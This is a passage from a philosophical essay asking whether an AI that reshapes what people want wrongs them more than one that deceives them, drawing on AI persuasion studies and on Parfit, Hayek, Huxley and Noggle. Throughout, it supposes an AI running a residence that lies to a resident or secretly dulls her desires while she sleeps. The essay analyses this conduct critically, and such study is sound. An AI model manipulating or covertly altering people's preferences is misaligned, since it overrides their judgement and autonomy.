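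### A change in what people do

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Of the 2,888 participants, 1,528 first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, 1,019 talked to one of 18 professional canvassers, and the rest, the control group, had an unrelated conversation. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

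The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. A participant who already cared about children in need could have given more simply because she came to believe that 50 pence would do more good than she had thought. In that case, the AI would have changed her behaviour by changing a belief. But the participants themselves didn't single out this explanation. They rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms the researchers asked about, including stirring emotion and making people expect to regret not giving.

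About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1 and the same choice. By then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what people gave. If the AI had made participants care much more about the charity, some of that concern would probably have shown in the second decision, although a small increase could have gone undetected.

Changes in attitude are also a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Earlier work on AI and political action, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that the effects of AI persuasion on the two could be uncorrelated. An AI may shift someone's stated view by 13 points with little effect on what she does, or get her to act without changing her general views.

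### Moral judgements

Moral judgements seem closer to what people fundamentally care about. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues had 53 people at the University of Hong Kong rate how immoral eight scenarios were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). In one scenario, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. Participants then spent five minutes with a chatbot built on ByteDance's model Doubao 1.5 pro. The chatbot tried to change their ratings of four scenarios and, for the other four, chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

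The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. When it argued for leniency, the average rating among the 47 people who completed the study fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, which it did with only 26 of them, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the scenarios in the control condition barely changed. Teng and colleagues write that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant.

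The study's design leaves open another explanation, regression to the mean. Someone whose considered view of a scenario is about 6 will sometimes rate it 7 and sometimes 5. If her first rating is a 7, her next will probably be lower even if nothing persuades her. Because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, persuasion and chance would have moved them in the same direction. The control group's average might not show this drift, because it combined high and low first ratings, whose opposite movements could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

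Even if the shifts are real, they are shifts in judgements about particular acts. A participant who becomes more lenient towards the manager may care less about fairness than before, or she may have thought of a circumstance that would excuse him, or decided that loyalty to family counts for something here, as she always believed it did elsewhere. If her values had changed in general, she would probably also have favoured a milder punishment, but the chatbot's effect on punishment ratings was small and inconsistent. Teng and colleagues think this is because they had instructed the chatbot to try to change only the ratings of immorality.

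They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because people found the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since a person can notice that a chatbot is arguing for leniency and still find it just as convincing as a neutral one.

*When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, also reports that AI can manipulate moral choices, but its experiment measures how well AI predicts moral disagreements between people. Deng, Wang and colleagues collected yes-or-no answers to everyday moral dilemmas from 200 people. They used each person's answers to train a small BERT-type language model to predict that person's answers to other dilemmas. When they picked dilemmas on which two people's models disagreed, the two people disagreed 6 per cent more often than on dilemmas picked by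 a model without this training. The direction of the disagreements also matched the predictions 29 per cent better.

Choosing questions on which people are already likely to differ does not change their answers, just as a pollster does not change opinions by asking about abortion instead of road repairs. The experiment is still relevant to an AI that controls what people see. If the AI can predict which choices will divide two residents, it can decide whether those choices come up, and so affect how much the residents quarrel without changing their values.

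### Which values come first

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values more directly. They randomly assigned 200 adults in the United States to talk with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, or to read a fixed text written by AI. Each participant wrote advice on three dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better-paid job in another city when his partner likes the city where they live, and filled in part of a standard questionnaire about values after each one. Participants talked with the AI or read the AI-written text only for the second dilemma.

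The AI systems had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" that helps people reason without recommending a decision or advocating any value. The fixed text restated considerations already in the dilemma, so the comparison shows what conversation added beyond the effect of reading AI-written text.

The questionnaire describes people with various aims, and participants say how much they resemble each one, on a scale from 1 to 6. Their answers give scores for four groups of values. Openness to change (O) and self-enhancement (E), which covers achievement and power, concern a person's own interests. Conservation (C), which covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence (T), which covers care for others, concern relations with other people. Rahman and colleagues combined the scores into a single measure of personal focus:

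(4O + 3E)/7 − (C + T)/2

The first term is larger when a person gives more importance to her own interests, and the second when she gives more to her relations with others. The weights reflect how many questions measure each group of values. Each score is relative to the person's average answer, because someone who rates everything 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates everything 3. A person can therefore score higher on personal focus without caring any less about others, if her own interests have come to matter more to her by comparison.

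Personal focus rose 0.31 to 0.43 points more among participants who talked with an AI than among those who read the fixed text. This is about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a small to medium effect, and most of the difference came from self-enhancement. All three systems moved people in much the same direction. By the third dilemma, which participants worked through without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

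Such a quick return resembles a change in salience, of the kind Dietrich and List described, more than a change in fundamental preferences. The conversation may have made people think more about career and status without changing how much they cared about them. Rahman and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They distinguish the values active during a particular judgement from a person's broader hierarchy of values, which usually changes over years, and they note that the influence of recently encountered ideas tends to fade.

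A temporary shift can still matter if someone makes an irreversible decision during it. A resident who signs away her right to leave while comfort matters most to her is still bound after her priorities return to normal. But the experiment does not show that the shift altered any decisions, because the researchers did not score which course of action participants recommended. They also detected no convergence in participants' values or advice, although the advice reused words and ideas from each person's own conversation.

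Despite this fading, changes in value priorities can last for weeks. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments in which researchers tried to change people's value priorities, often by having them reflect on particular values, and produced small to medium effects. The effects of one such 30-minute intervention were still detectable four weeks later. An AI instructed to promote a value might therefore have a longer-lasting effect than one instructed to stay neutral.

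### Wanting an AI's company

An AI could create a want for companionship that it then satisfies. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compares AI systems that seek a relationship with the user to systems that avoid one. A steering vector adjusts a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Researchers can vary the strength of this adjustment, so they can treat relationship-seeking as a dose.

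People who talked to relationship-seeking AI reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship, by 5.83 percentage points after adjusting for how they felt at the start. The effect was largest when the AI was moderately relationship-seeking and smaller when it was more so. People who were more distressed at the thought of separation from the AI also intended to seek more companionship, and this link was stronger with relationship-seeking AI. The researchers say this association is consistent with a cycle in which exposure to such AI increases demand for it.

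The evidence from participants' behavior was less clear. The researchers treated saying goodbye to the AI as a sign of attachment, but on average participants did so no more often with relationship-seeking systems than with relationship-avoiding ones. This was partly because they also said goodbye fairly often to the most relationship-avoiding versions.

An increased intention to seek companionship from an AI may come from a new belief rather than a new underlying desire. Someone who has never talked at length with a friendly AI doesn't know how pleasant or consoling it is. If she enjoys it and plans to do it again, she has learned something about the AI's company, as she might learn that she likes olives by trying them. Her underlying wish for company need not have changed. This explanation would be less plausible if people came to want the AI's company more without enjoying it more, because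 the experience would then have taught them nothing in its favour.

The same ambiguity would arise for the resident. Suppose she stops asking to visit her sister after some months of warm evening conversations with the AI. She may want company as much as before and find that the AI provides it better, or she may have stopped caring about her sister in particular. The first would be a preference for the AI derived from her wish for company, and she might reverse it if the conversations became dull. Only the second would be a change in whom she cares about for their own sake.

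### Measuring a lasting change in fundamental preferences

In the experiments on attitudes, moral judgements and values, a control group provides an estimate of the no-influence baseline, meaning how people's attitudes would have developed without the AI's influence. The estimate holds only for groups. Hackenburg and colleagues can say that AI moved average agreement by about 13 points, but not how a particular participant would have felt without the conversation. Sharma and colleagues had no control group, because they only observed what users chose to do. They found that potentially disempowering conversations were more common in late 2025 than a year earlier, but could not tell whether the AI, its users or the kind of person who leaves feedback had changed.

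Even with a good baseline, researchers need to correct false beliefs to separate changes in belief from changes in preference. Suppose an AI raises people's support for a policy by 13 points, and researchers then convince participants that every false claim it made was false. If support falls by 9 points, at least that much of the increase depended on falsehoods. The other 4 points might rest on true claims, on arguments that people still find persuasive, or on a change in what they care about. To isolate a change in what people care about, researchers would also have to give the control group the same true information and check whether a difference remained. They would then need to measure again later, since Rahman and colleagues' results show how fast a shift in reported values can disappear.

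The conversations in these experiments lasted from a few minutes to about 15 minutes, and participants then went home to people and surroundings that the AI did not control. Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversations as a subject for future work, because nobody can infer from one conversation whether the effects of many would fade, persist or build on each other. An AI that runs a residence would talk to people every day and decide what they did between conversations. An experiment with a single conversation could not detect a taste that fades over years of disuse.

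## Why might it be worse to shape what people want?

The experiments so far have found no lasting change in a fundamental preference, so they can't show whether such a change would be worse than a lasting false belief. The deceived resident overestimates the risk on the road and the altered resident no longer likes the coast, so both miss the same day trip. If the AI has wronged the altered resident more, the reason must be something other than the missed trip.

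### Whether facts can undo the change

One argument builds on the test in which someone tells both women the true accident rate:

1. Evidence can remove a false belief.
2. A changed fundamental preference rests on no false belief, so evidence has nothing to remove.
3. Other things being equal, it is worse to put a person into a state that evidence cannot get her out of.
4. So, other things being equal, it is worse to change a fundamental preference than to instil a false belief.

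Premise 1 fails for some beliefs. Suppose the AI also convinces the deceived resident that a road company pays visitors to play down accidents. She thinks it 80 per cent likely that the road is dangerous. She expects a visitor to call it safe with probability 0.9 if it is dangerous, since the company then has something to hide, and with probability 0.6 if it is not. A visitor now tells her, truthfully, that the road is safe. By Bayes's rule, her probability that it is dangerous becomes

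(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.72 / 0.84 ≈ 0.86

The truth has made her more afraid, and she has made no error in reasoning from what she believes.

A defender of the argument can correctly reply that her suspicion of visitors is also a false belief, which the company's accounts would refute. For almost any deceived person, we can describe evidence that would reveal the deception. But premise 3 is about the state the person is in, and evidence she will never see or never trust does not improve that state.

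Premise 2 is true, but other things besides evidence can change a preference. The altered resident may still want to keep a promise to take her niece to the beach, or hate the idea that anyone has tampered with her. She may go back to the coast because of desires like these, and a few visits may revive her old liking for it. She might also find out who dulled that liking. This wouldn't show her that her indifference is a mistake, but it could give her a motive to resist.

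Realists about value think that wants, like beliefs, can be mistaken. In *Rationality and Reasons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (2001) wrote that facts give us reasons when they count in favour of a belief, a desire or an action. He contrasted desire-based theories, on which all practical reasons come from a person's desires or aims, with value-based theories, on which they come from facts about what is worth wanting or doing. Suppose a resident will be in agony next month unless she sees a dentist, and an AI makes her indifferent to that agony. On a value-based theory, what the agony will be like gives her a reason to want to avoid it, and her indifference is a mistake.

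If the realists are right, some altered wants conflict with facts. This helps less with a preference for the coast, because few realists would say that the facts about the sea require anyone to prefer it to the hills. Informing a person can also fail to correct a mistaken want. The resident who is indifferent to her toothache may already predict the pain perfectly, in which case describing it to her won't make her care about it.

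The correction argument therefore shows a difference in how easily people can detect and undo the harm. An outsider can check an accident figure, and once the resident accepts the true one, she can reconsider using her own values. Restoring a lost liking usually takes longer and may fail. But a well-defended false belief can last a lifetime, while the shift in value priorities that Rahman and colleagues measured had almost disappeared by the next dilemma.

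The argument also assumes that the altered resident's condition is bad for her. When a smoker loses his craving under hypnosis, no fact can correct the change, but nobody thinks he is worse off for that. Explaining how the resident differs from the smoker requires an account of what is good for a person.

### What a fully informed person would want

People often want things that turn out badly because they were misinformed. Many philosophers have therefore defined a person's good by what she would want if she knew more. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered one such definition, which Parfit (1984) quotes in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*. On it, a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw, and fully imagined, the consequences of every course open to him. Definitions of this kind support another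 argument:

1. What is good for a person is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well.
2. Knowing the facts removes the effects of deception on what she wants.
3. Knowing the facts does not restore a fundamental preference that someone has altered.
4. So deception leaves the standard of her good where it was, and altering a fundamental preference moves it.

On the informed-desire theory, the deceived resident is worse off by 8 for staying at home, because she would value the trip at 8 if she knew the true risk. The altered resident would value the trip at −1 however much she knew about the road, so she is better off by 1 for staying at home. The theory therefore implies that the AI harmed the deceived resident and slightly benefited the altered one, even though both missed the same trip.

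Taken at face value, this argument implies that deception is worse than changing preferences. It is a reason against changing preferences only if one already believes that the resident whose preferences were changed has lost something, and concludes that the theory fails to account for that loss.

Premise 3 has exceptions, because Sidgwick's definition requires the person to imagine the consequences fully as well as know them. If the altered resident has merely stopped thinking about the sea, picturing a morning on the beach might bring the old liking back. Picturing it would not help if the AI has reduced her capacity to enjoy the place, because she would then accurately imagine a dull morning.

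One possible fix is to count only desires that fit with the rest of what the person wants. Suppose five of the resident's attitudes concern the coast: she likes being there, treasures her photographs of it, hopes to swim there again, recommends it to friends and is proud of having grown up nearby. If the AI reverses only her liking, her new dislike conflicts with the other four attitudes, and the rule would probably restore the liking. If the AI reverses four of the five, the same rule would discard the one that remains, completing the change the AI began. The rule would also exclude harmless oddities, such as a pacifist's love of war films.

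Another repair uses meta-preferences to ignore any desire that the person would prefer not to have. Parfit showed that this goes wrong for pain. Someone in agony intensely wants the agony to stop, and he would also prefer not to have that desire, since without it he would not be suffering. If we ignored the desire, we would have to conclude that the agony is not bad for him.

Even a better-drafted rule would have trouble with an AI that can also change people's preferences about their own preferences. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Alexandra Zinke considers the objection that changing someone's preferences violates her wish that nobody interfere with them. Zinke replies that one could change that wish first. An AI could remove the resident's objection to being altered, then her liking for the coast, and leave her with no frustrated preference at any level.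 Zinke grants that a preference that nobody interfere with this very preference can't be changed without violating it, but she adds that enough satisfaction elsewhere might outweigh that violation.

The repair works if it uses the meta-preferences the resident had before the AI influenced them. But then it works because it defers to her earlier self, rather than because of the extra information. This authority of a past self needs a justification, since people also revise their views about how they should change for good reasons, and holding them to the old views is a form of preference lock-in.

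Sidgwick gave up the purely factual definition and concluded that a person's good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason. This assumes that some things are worth desiring and others are not. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, Daniel Hausman (2012) also rejects the idea that well-being consists in satisfying preferences, even informed and rational ones.

So the idealisation argument identifies a difference in kind, but only for people who accept an informed-desire theory. More information would bring the deceived resident back to her old standard, but would not do so for the altered resident, however much she received. The theory provides no way to judge whether the altered resident is worse off under her new standard, because it has no other standard to compare it with.

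### Who sets the measure

The same difficulty is more serious when the party that changed the standard is also the party whose conduct one wants to judge. That suggests an argument about what satisfied preferences can prove:

1. How well off a person is depends on how far her preferences are satisfied.
2. An AI that can set her preferences can make them fit whatever it provides.
3. If an agent can adjust a measure to fit whatever it does, a good score is no evidence that it has done well.
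4. So the satisfaction of preferences that an AI has set is no evidence that the AI has benefited her.

Much AI development assumes something close to Premise 1. Julia Li (2026) reports in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that developers of most widely deployed systems assume, openly or not, that a system which follows human preferences will also follow human values. She also cites other researchers' warning that systems aligned with thinly described values may enforce norms that arose from manipulation or addiction.

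Zinke's "preference adjustment machine" is the extreme case of premise 2. The machine deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her the strongest possible preference for whatever happens to be true. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she wants it to be even. Her satisfaction reaches its maximum, though nothing outside her head has changed. *Trivially Satisfied Desires* (Luca Hemmerich, 2023) treats desires that are this easy to satisfy as a general problem for theories that equate well-being with getting what one wants.

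Deception can also raise the satisfaction score. The deceived resident wants to stay at home and gets to stay, but an inspector can expose her loss by telling her the true accident rate. To find a loss for the resident whose wants were altered, he would need another standard, such as her earlier preferences or a view about what makes a life good. The two cases differ in kind, because even an inspector who knew all the facts would need such a standard. This limits what he can infer from her satisfaction, but her altered life might still be a good one.

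Zinke also thinks that changing preferences is sometimes right. For example, if a teenager with a terrible voice longs to be a pop star, her parents might do well to interest her in painting. If a couple can afford only one honeymoon and disagree about whether to go to the sea or the mountains, it would be better for one of them to change their preference. Zinke suggests satisfying the preferences people already have and changing them only when that is impossible. She admits that a theory that values only satisfied preferences gives no reason to put existing ones first. That reason seems to come from a separate value, either autonomy or people forming their own wants.

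### Creating a want and supplying it

Parfit's best-known case against adding up satisfied desires involves someone who creates a desire and then supplies what satisfies it. He injects a woman with a drug that makes her wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it would become very painful if she went an hour without the drug. He gives her enough to last her whole life. The injections give her no pleasure, and her life is otherwise unchanged.

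Suppose that each day an addict's desire for her daily injection has a strength of 10, and her wish not to be addicted has a strength of 1. If she gets the injections, then on a theory that adds up fulfilled desires and subtracts frustrated ones, she is better off by 9 a day, or 3,285 over a year. Parfit found this implausible and proposed counting only "global" preferences, which are about all of one's life or a part of it considered as a whole. She would prefer a life without the addiction whether or not she had it, so on the global theory the injections do her no good.

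Chris Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, doubts that the case is possible. The woman is supposed to want the injection strongly, know that she is getting it and still want it while it happens, yet feel no pleasure. But on Parfit's own account, a pleasant experience is one that a person wants while having it, so the injection would have to be pleasant. The supplier would then be like a friend who introduces her to a harmless food that she comes to crave every day and can always get. Heathwood thinks the word "addiction" misleads readers into assuming that something bad is going on.

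His objection weakens the case as a refutation of adding up desires, but it does not restore satisfied desire as evidence that she has benefited. If a pleasant experience is simply one that a person wants, whoever controls her wants also controls her pleasures. The supplier may have given her something worth having, as the friend did, but the strength of her craving cannot show whether he has.

Heathwood gives a harder case, in which a billionaire offers someone a new city, career and circle of friends, none of which appeals to her, along with a "complacency pill" that will gradually make her want all of them and stop missing her old life. She will end up with far more of her desires fulfilled. Heathwood wouldn't take the offer, but he believes the new life would be better for the person who took it, because he judges each life by the desires she would have while living it. The alternative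 is to judge both lives by the desires she actually has. Then the new life is worse if she turns it down, and better if she accepts it and the pill works, so which life is better depends on the choice the judgment was supposed to guide.

The forum essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* argues, to the contrary, that taking a similar pill could be worse for a happy person who prefers to honour the particular people and projects she now cares about, even though her lifetime satisfaction would rise. She does not regard them as replaceable sources of satisfaction. The verdict on the altered resident likewise depends on whether one judges by her old liking for the coast or by her new one, so counting satisfied preferences gives no answer until someone decides which preferences to count.

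Some philosophers would give the supplier no credit. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), Christoph Fehige argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference. He writes that "we have obligations to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers". On this view, the daily doses are worth 0 instead of 10, her dislike of the addiction still counts for −1, and the drug leaves her worse off. Likewise, Zinke's machine would gain nothing by making people want an even number of fish.

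But Fehige's principle helps much less with the AI in the residence, which removes a want. If only frustration matters, ending her wish for the coast is as good as granting it, and an AI that deleted every unmet desire would eliminate all frustration. To avoid this conclusion, we would have to count a preference even after it has been deleted, which again gives authority to the person's earlier self.

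Fehige's view has a drawback even where it helps. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, an essay on a related principle about creating people, objects to purely negative views, on which we have reasons to avoid bad outcomes but no comparable reasons to want good ones. The usual analogy is with promises, since nobody has a reason to make extra promises just to keep them. That reasoning seems right about promises and the drug but wrong about a child who learns to love music, unless the gain lies in something other than the satisfied preference, such as the pleasure or the music itself.

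### Galbraith, Hayek and the origin of wants

Economists have had a similar dispute. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that much production in rich countries satisfies wants that production itself creates, which he called the "dependence effect". Because people would not feel these wants if nobody had contrived them, he thought that satisfying them could not be urgent or justify making more goods.

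Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 with *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*. He accepted that production helps create wants but denied that this makes them unimportant. He thought that our innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn nearly all the others by living among people who enjoy things. Nobody would feel a need for novels if no one had written any. Schools deliberately teach pupils to love literature, and this does not make the literature worthless. Hayek observed that people's surroundings shape their opinions and beliefs in much the same way. An outside origin therefore neither discredits a want nor distinguishes wants from beliefs.

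Hayek conceded, however, that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thought no producer could, because each one competes with all the others for the consumer's attention, and even a consumer under pressure from a single producer would soon feel the much stronger influence of other people's example. Milton Friedman later rejected Galbraith's main complaints about the industrial system, arguing that they rested on hypotheses that fail when tested against evidence.

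Hayek's safeguards may both be absent in the residence. One AI supplies everything, including to the neighbours whose example might have offset its influence. A resident whose AI has plenty of films and few vehicles could come to love films, see her neighbours loving them, and meet nobody who goes to the beach. Real chatbot users, by contrast, can switch to a rival product and talk to people who don't use chatbots.

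Hayek's main point holds even in the residence, where a love of films is not worthless just because an AI produced it. But the fact that she gets what she wants does not show that the AI has done well by her. In the markets Hayek described, competition and other people's example give that inference some support.

### A contented Delta

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes a state with the power that Hayek said producers lack. It breeds people in bottles, sorts them into castes and conditions them to like the lives it has planned for them. In an early chapter, eight-month-old babies of the Delta caste crawl towards books and bright roses. A nurse sets off sirens and then gives them a mild electric shock. After about two hundred repetitions, they will hate books and flowers for life. An official explains that the state used to teach the lower castes to love flowers so that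 they would pay to travel to the country. But a love of nature created no work for factories, so the state now conditions them to hate the country and love country sports, which require both transport and equipment.

An adult Delta is content. He has his work, his sports and a ration of the drug soma, and he doesn't miss flowers. We can compare him with an imagined Delta who was deceived instead. This second man still loves flowers, but his teachers have convinced him that their scent is poisonous. He avoids them too, and is just as cheerful. The two men fare as follows under the main theories of well-being.

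| Theory of well-being | The Delta who hates flowers | The Delta who thinks flowers are poisonous |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism: pleasure and the absence of pain are what count | Worse off only if flowers would have added to his pleasure overall | The same |
| Satisfaction of the preferences he actually has | Not worse off, since he wants to avoid flowers and does | Hardly worse off, since on balance he wants to avoid them too |
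| Satisfaction of the preferences he would have if informed | Not worse off, since the facts about flowers do not remove his hatred | Worse off, since he would seek them out if he knew they were harmless |
| Objective list: some things are good or bad for people whatever they want | Worse off, through manipulation and the loss of beauty | Worse off, through deception, ignorance and the loss of beauty |

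Only the informed-preference theory clearly implies that one man is worse off than the other, and the worse-off man is the one who was deceived. On hedonism, the immediate loss is the same, although the deceived man's pleasure would be easier to restore, since he needs only the truth and the other man needs years of reconditioning. On the objective list theory, both treatments are bad for the men. Parfit's examples of things that might be bad for people include being manipulated and being deceived, and he doesn't rank one above the other. None of these theories implies that changing what a person wants is in itself worse for him than deceiving him.

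The theories differ more in whether conditioning people can make their lives count as good. On either preference theory, the state can secure a good result by conditioning people to want what they get. A good result is a little harder to secure on hedonism, because the Deltas must actually enjoy their sports, but conditioning also affects what people enjoy. Nothing the state does to a Delta can change whether an objective list includes beauty or knowledge. Parfit also discusses a composite view, on which the best thing for a person is to enjoy things worth enjoying. On that view, a Delta's pleasure in his sports has some value, but less than if the sports were more worthwhile.

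One problem with an objective list is that someone has to decide what goes on it. Another is that an AI that enforced the list against people's wishes could be as domineering as one that rewrote those wishes. The resident liked the coast before the AI intervened, so one can ask what her earlier self would have said. One cannot ask this about the Deltas, because the state began shaping their wants before they had settled preferences. Parents and schools do the same to every child, so the early start cannot be what is wrong with the state's actions. Whether the Deltas' wants are in any sense their own is a further question.

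Mustapha Mond, the World Controller in Huxley's *Brave New World*, keeps forbidden books in a safe, has read Shakespeare, and admits that his society has given up art and science for stability and comfort. He thinks the exchange is worthwhile, and one can argue with him about that because he knows both sides. The Deltas would probably agree with him if asked, but he had already decided what they would like and dislike, including flowers.

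## Why might the method of influence matter more than its target?

In *Brave New World*, a nurse uses sirens and electric shocks to turn babies against flowers. A reader who recoils may be objecting to the shocks, or to the change in what the children will want for the rest of their lives. Because the scene includes both, we can't tell from it which one matters. Suppose a teacher told older children honestly why flowers bored her, and some of them came to agree. She too would have changed what they want, but hardly anyone would object. If her method explains the difference, then shaping what people want may not be a special kind of wrong.

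### Leading someone astray

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) gives an account of manipulation that treats beliefs and desires alike. Noggle starts with eight cases that all seem manipulative. In one, a swindler pretends to be a police officer and gets a woman to withdraw her savings. In another, Satan reminds Christ, who is fasting, that he is hungry and could turn stones into bread. In a third, B. F. Skinner's students are said to have paid attention only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. Only the swindler lies, so lying cannot explain what is wrong in all three.

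Noggle argues that people have three psychological "levers", belief, desire and emotion, and that each has ideals it can meet or miss. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. Suppose Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that she may lose her job so that she will be too anxious to argue. He gives that worry more weight than it deserves. Desires should match what the person believes she has most reason to do, and Skinner's desire to lecture from a hallway presumably did not, since he saw no reason to lecture there.

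On this account, manipulating someone means trying to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting. Noggle thinks this is wrong because rational and moral agents aim at those ideals, and trying to thwart that aim treats a person as less than a person. This explanation applies to all three levers, so an AI that lies about the road would commit the same wrong as one that conditions a resident to want what she sees no reason to want.

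The account also explains why people object to some changes in desire and welcome others. If a psychologist uses conditioning to give a patient desires that fit the patient's own beliefs about what he has reason to do, Noggle calls it therapy. He would call it manipulation if the psychologist were trying to make the patient's desires conflict with those beliefs. He also does not consider it manipulative to describe starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight. For Noggle, whether influence is manipulative depends on the direction in which the influencer means to move the other person, not on the technique.

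Noggle measures that direction by what the influencer thinks is ideal for the other person. He wants manipulation to parallel lying, since someone who asserts what he believes is false is lying even if it turns out to be true. He also thinks people should be able to tell whether they are breaking a rule against manipulation. So a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear does not manipulate his listeners, because he thinks the fear is appropriate. Noggle adds that the racist may still be doing something worse than manipulation.

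### The ideal for a desire

The resident's belief about the road is judged by the facts, but Noggle judges her desires by another of her own attitudes. This difference matters when an AI dulls her liking for the coast.

Suppose she thinks she ought to visit the coast because she promised to take her niece. If the AI removes her desire to go, she still believes she has most reason to go but no longer wants to. Her desire has fallen short of the ideal, and if the AI intended this, it has manipulated her.

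But suppose her only reason for going was that she enjoyed it. The AI lowers the outing's value to her from 10 to 1, and she correctly concludes that going is no longer worth the risk, which counts 2 against it. She now believes she has most reason to stay at home, and she wants to, so her desire fits her belief as well as it did before. By Noggle's standard, nothing is wrong with her new desire, although this is the case that most needs explaining.

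Realism about value would not help much here, since few realists think anyone is required to be fond of the sea. Anne Barnhill's version of the account, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, adds that the person typically falls short of the ideals in ways that are not in her self-interest. The difficulty is then to say what counts as self-interest, and preference-based theories of a person's good do not easily explain what the altered resident has lost.

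Measuring the ideal by the influencer's view creates a further problem with AI systems. A steward might sincerely believe that the resident would be better off without her longing for the coast, and dull it without telling her. On Noggle's account, this is not manipulation. But he allows for other complaints, such as that a counsellor failed to respect someone's right to reject her advice. The steward's wrong seems better described as denying the resident a chance to refuse than as giving her a defective desire.

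A keeper might escape the definition even more easily. If it wants to free a vehicle and has no opinion about what the resident ideally should want, it does not intend to lead her astray. Michael Klenk's account, which the encyclopedia also describes, would cover this keeper. Klenk holds that a manipulator influences someone without caring whether the method reveals any reasons to her. On his view, that indifference is enough for manipulation, so nobody has to determine what the AI considers ideal.

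Noggle's account works well for beliefs and for desires that conflict with what a person thinks she has reason to do. It gives little guidance about fundamental preferences, because such a preference may itself be the source of her reasons. Joseph Raz, another philosopher quoted in the encyclopedia, avoids this problem. He writes that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". His objection is to how someone came to want something, so it does not require a view about what she ought to want.

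### Comparing methods and targets

To test whether the method matters more than the target, we need cases in which neither falsehood nor a bad outcome can explain our reaction. Suppose the road has deteriorated and the risk of an accident is now 15 per cent, though the resident still believes it is 2. By her own values, a trip is now worth 10 − 15 = −5, so she is better off at home. She stays home in each of the four cases below.

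| | Target: her belief about the road | Target: her liking for the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Method engages her judgement | The AI shows her the latest accident records, and she checks them | The AI says it hopes she may come to prefer the garden, and she agrees to spend a week there and see |
| Method bypasses her judgement | The AI implants the conviction that the risk is 15 per cent while she sleeps | The AI dulls her pleasure in the coast while she sleeps |

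Most people would probably accept both cases in the top row and object to both in the bottom row. The implanted belief is true and keeps her safe, but it was still wrong for the AI to implant it. The AI also fails to mention the accident records in both right-hand cases, so this omission cannot explain why one seems so much worse than the other. People's judgments differ by row, as we would expect if the method matters more than the target.

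The target may still affect how serious the wrong is. If the council repairs the road and the woman with the implanted belief accepts the news, she can enjoy the coast as much as ever, but the woman whose pleasure the AI dulled will get only a tenth as much from it. Someone could therefore agree that the AI wrongs both women for the same reason but hold that it has taken more from the second, and the four invented cases cannot rule out that view.

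Bypassing someone's judgement doesn't always make an influence wrong, either. A smoker who asks a hypnotist to remove his craving has used his judgement to authorise a method that works without it. The case in the bottom row seems different because the resident's judgement played no part in the process, even in the decision to begin it. Someone can also engage another person's judgement and still behave badly. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide for herself and has made clear that she doesn't want to hear them. He goes too far, though he doesn't manipulate her.

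The top right-hand case also shows a practical difference between the two targets. The AI can show the resident evidence about the road, but it cannot argue her out of enjoying the sea. It has to offer her an experience and let her find out what she thinks of it. Anyone trying to change fundamental preferences will therefore rely more often on habit, example, mood or drugs, and some of these can easily bypass the person's judgement. So even if the target has no moral importance of its own, attempts to shape what people want may be morally wrong more often than attempts to shape what they believe.

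### Doubts about autonomy

A natural explanation for the bottom row is that the AI violates the resident's autonomy, her ability to govern her own life. Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the duty not to manipulate or deceive people has fairly little to do with autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she gives two reasons. First, manipulators do not usually take away a person's power to choose, and they typically rely on her using it. Second, an autonomous person need not reject all manipulation, because much of it is harmless or even valuable. Buss's main example is romantic love, which people often, and perhaps necessarily, cultivate through manipulation.

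Buss's first point applies well to lies. The resident who hears a false accident figure still weighs the trip against the risk and makes her own decision. But the point would also apply to the woman whose liking the AI dulled while she slept, since she too decides each morning whether to travel. If it seems absurd to say that this AI didn't affect her autonomy, then autonomy must involve more than having choices to make. It might also require that nobody has secretly chosen the wants behind those choices.

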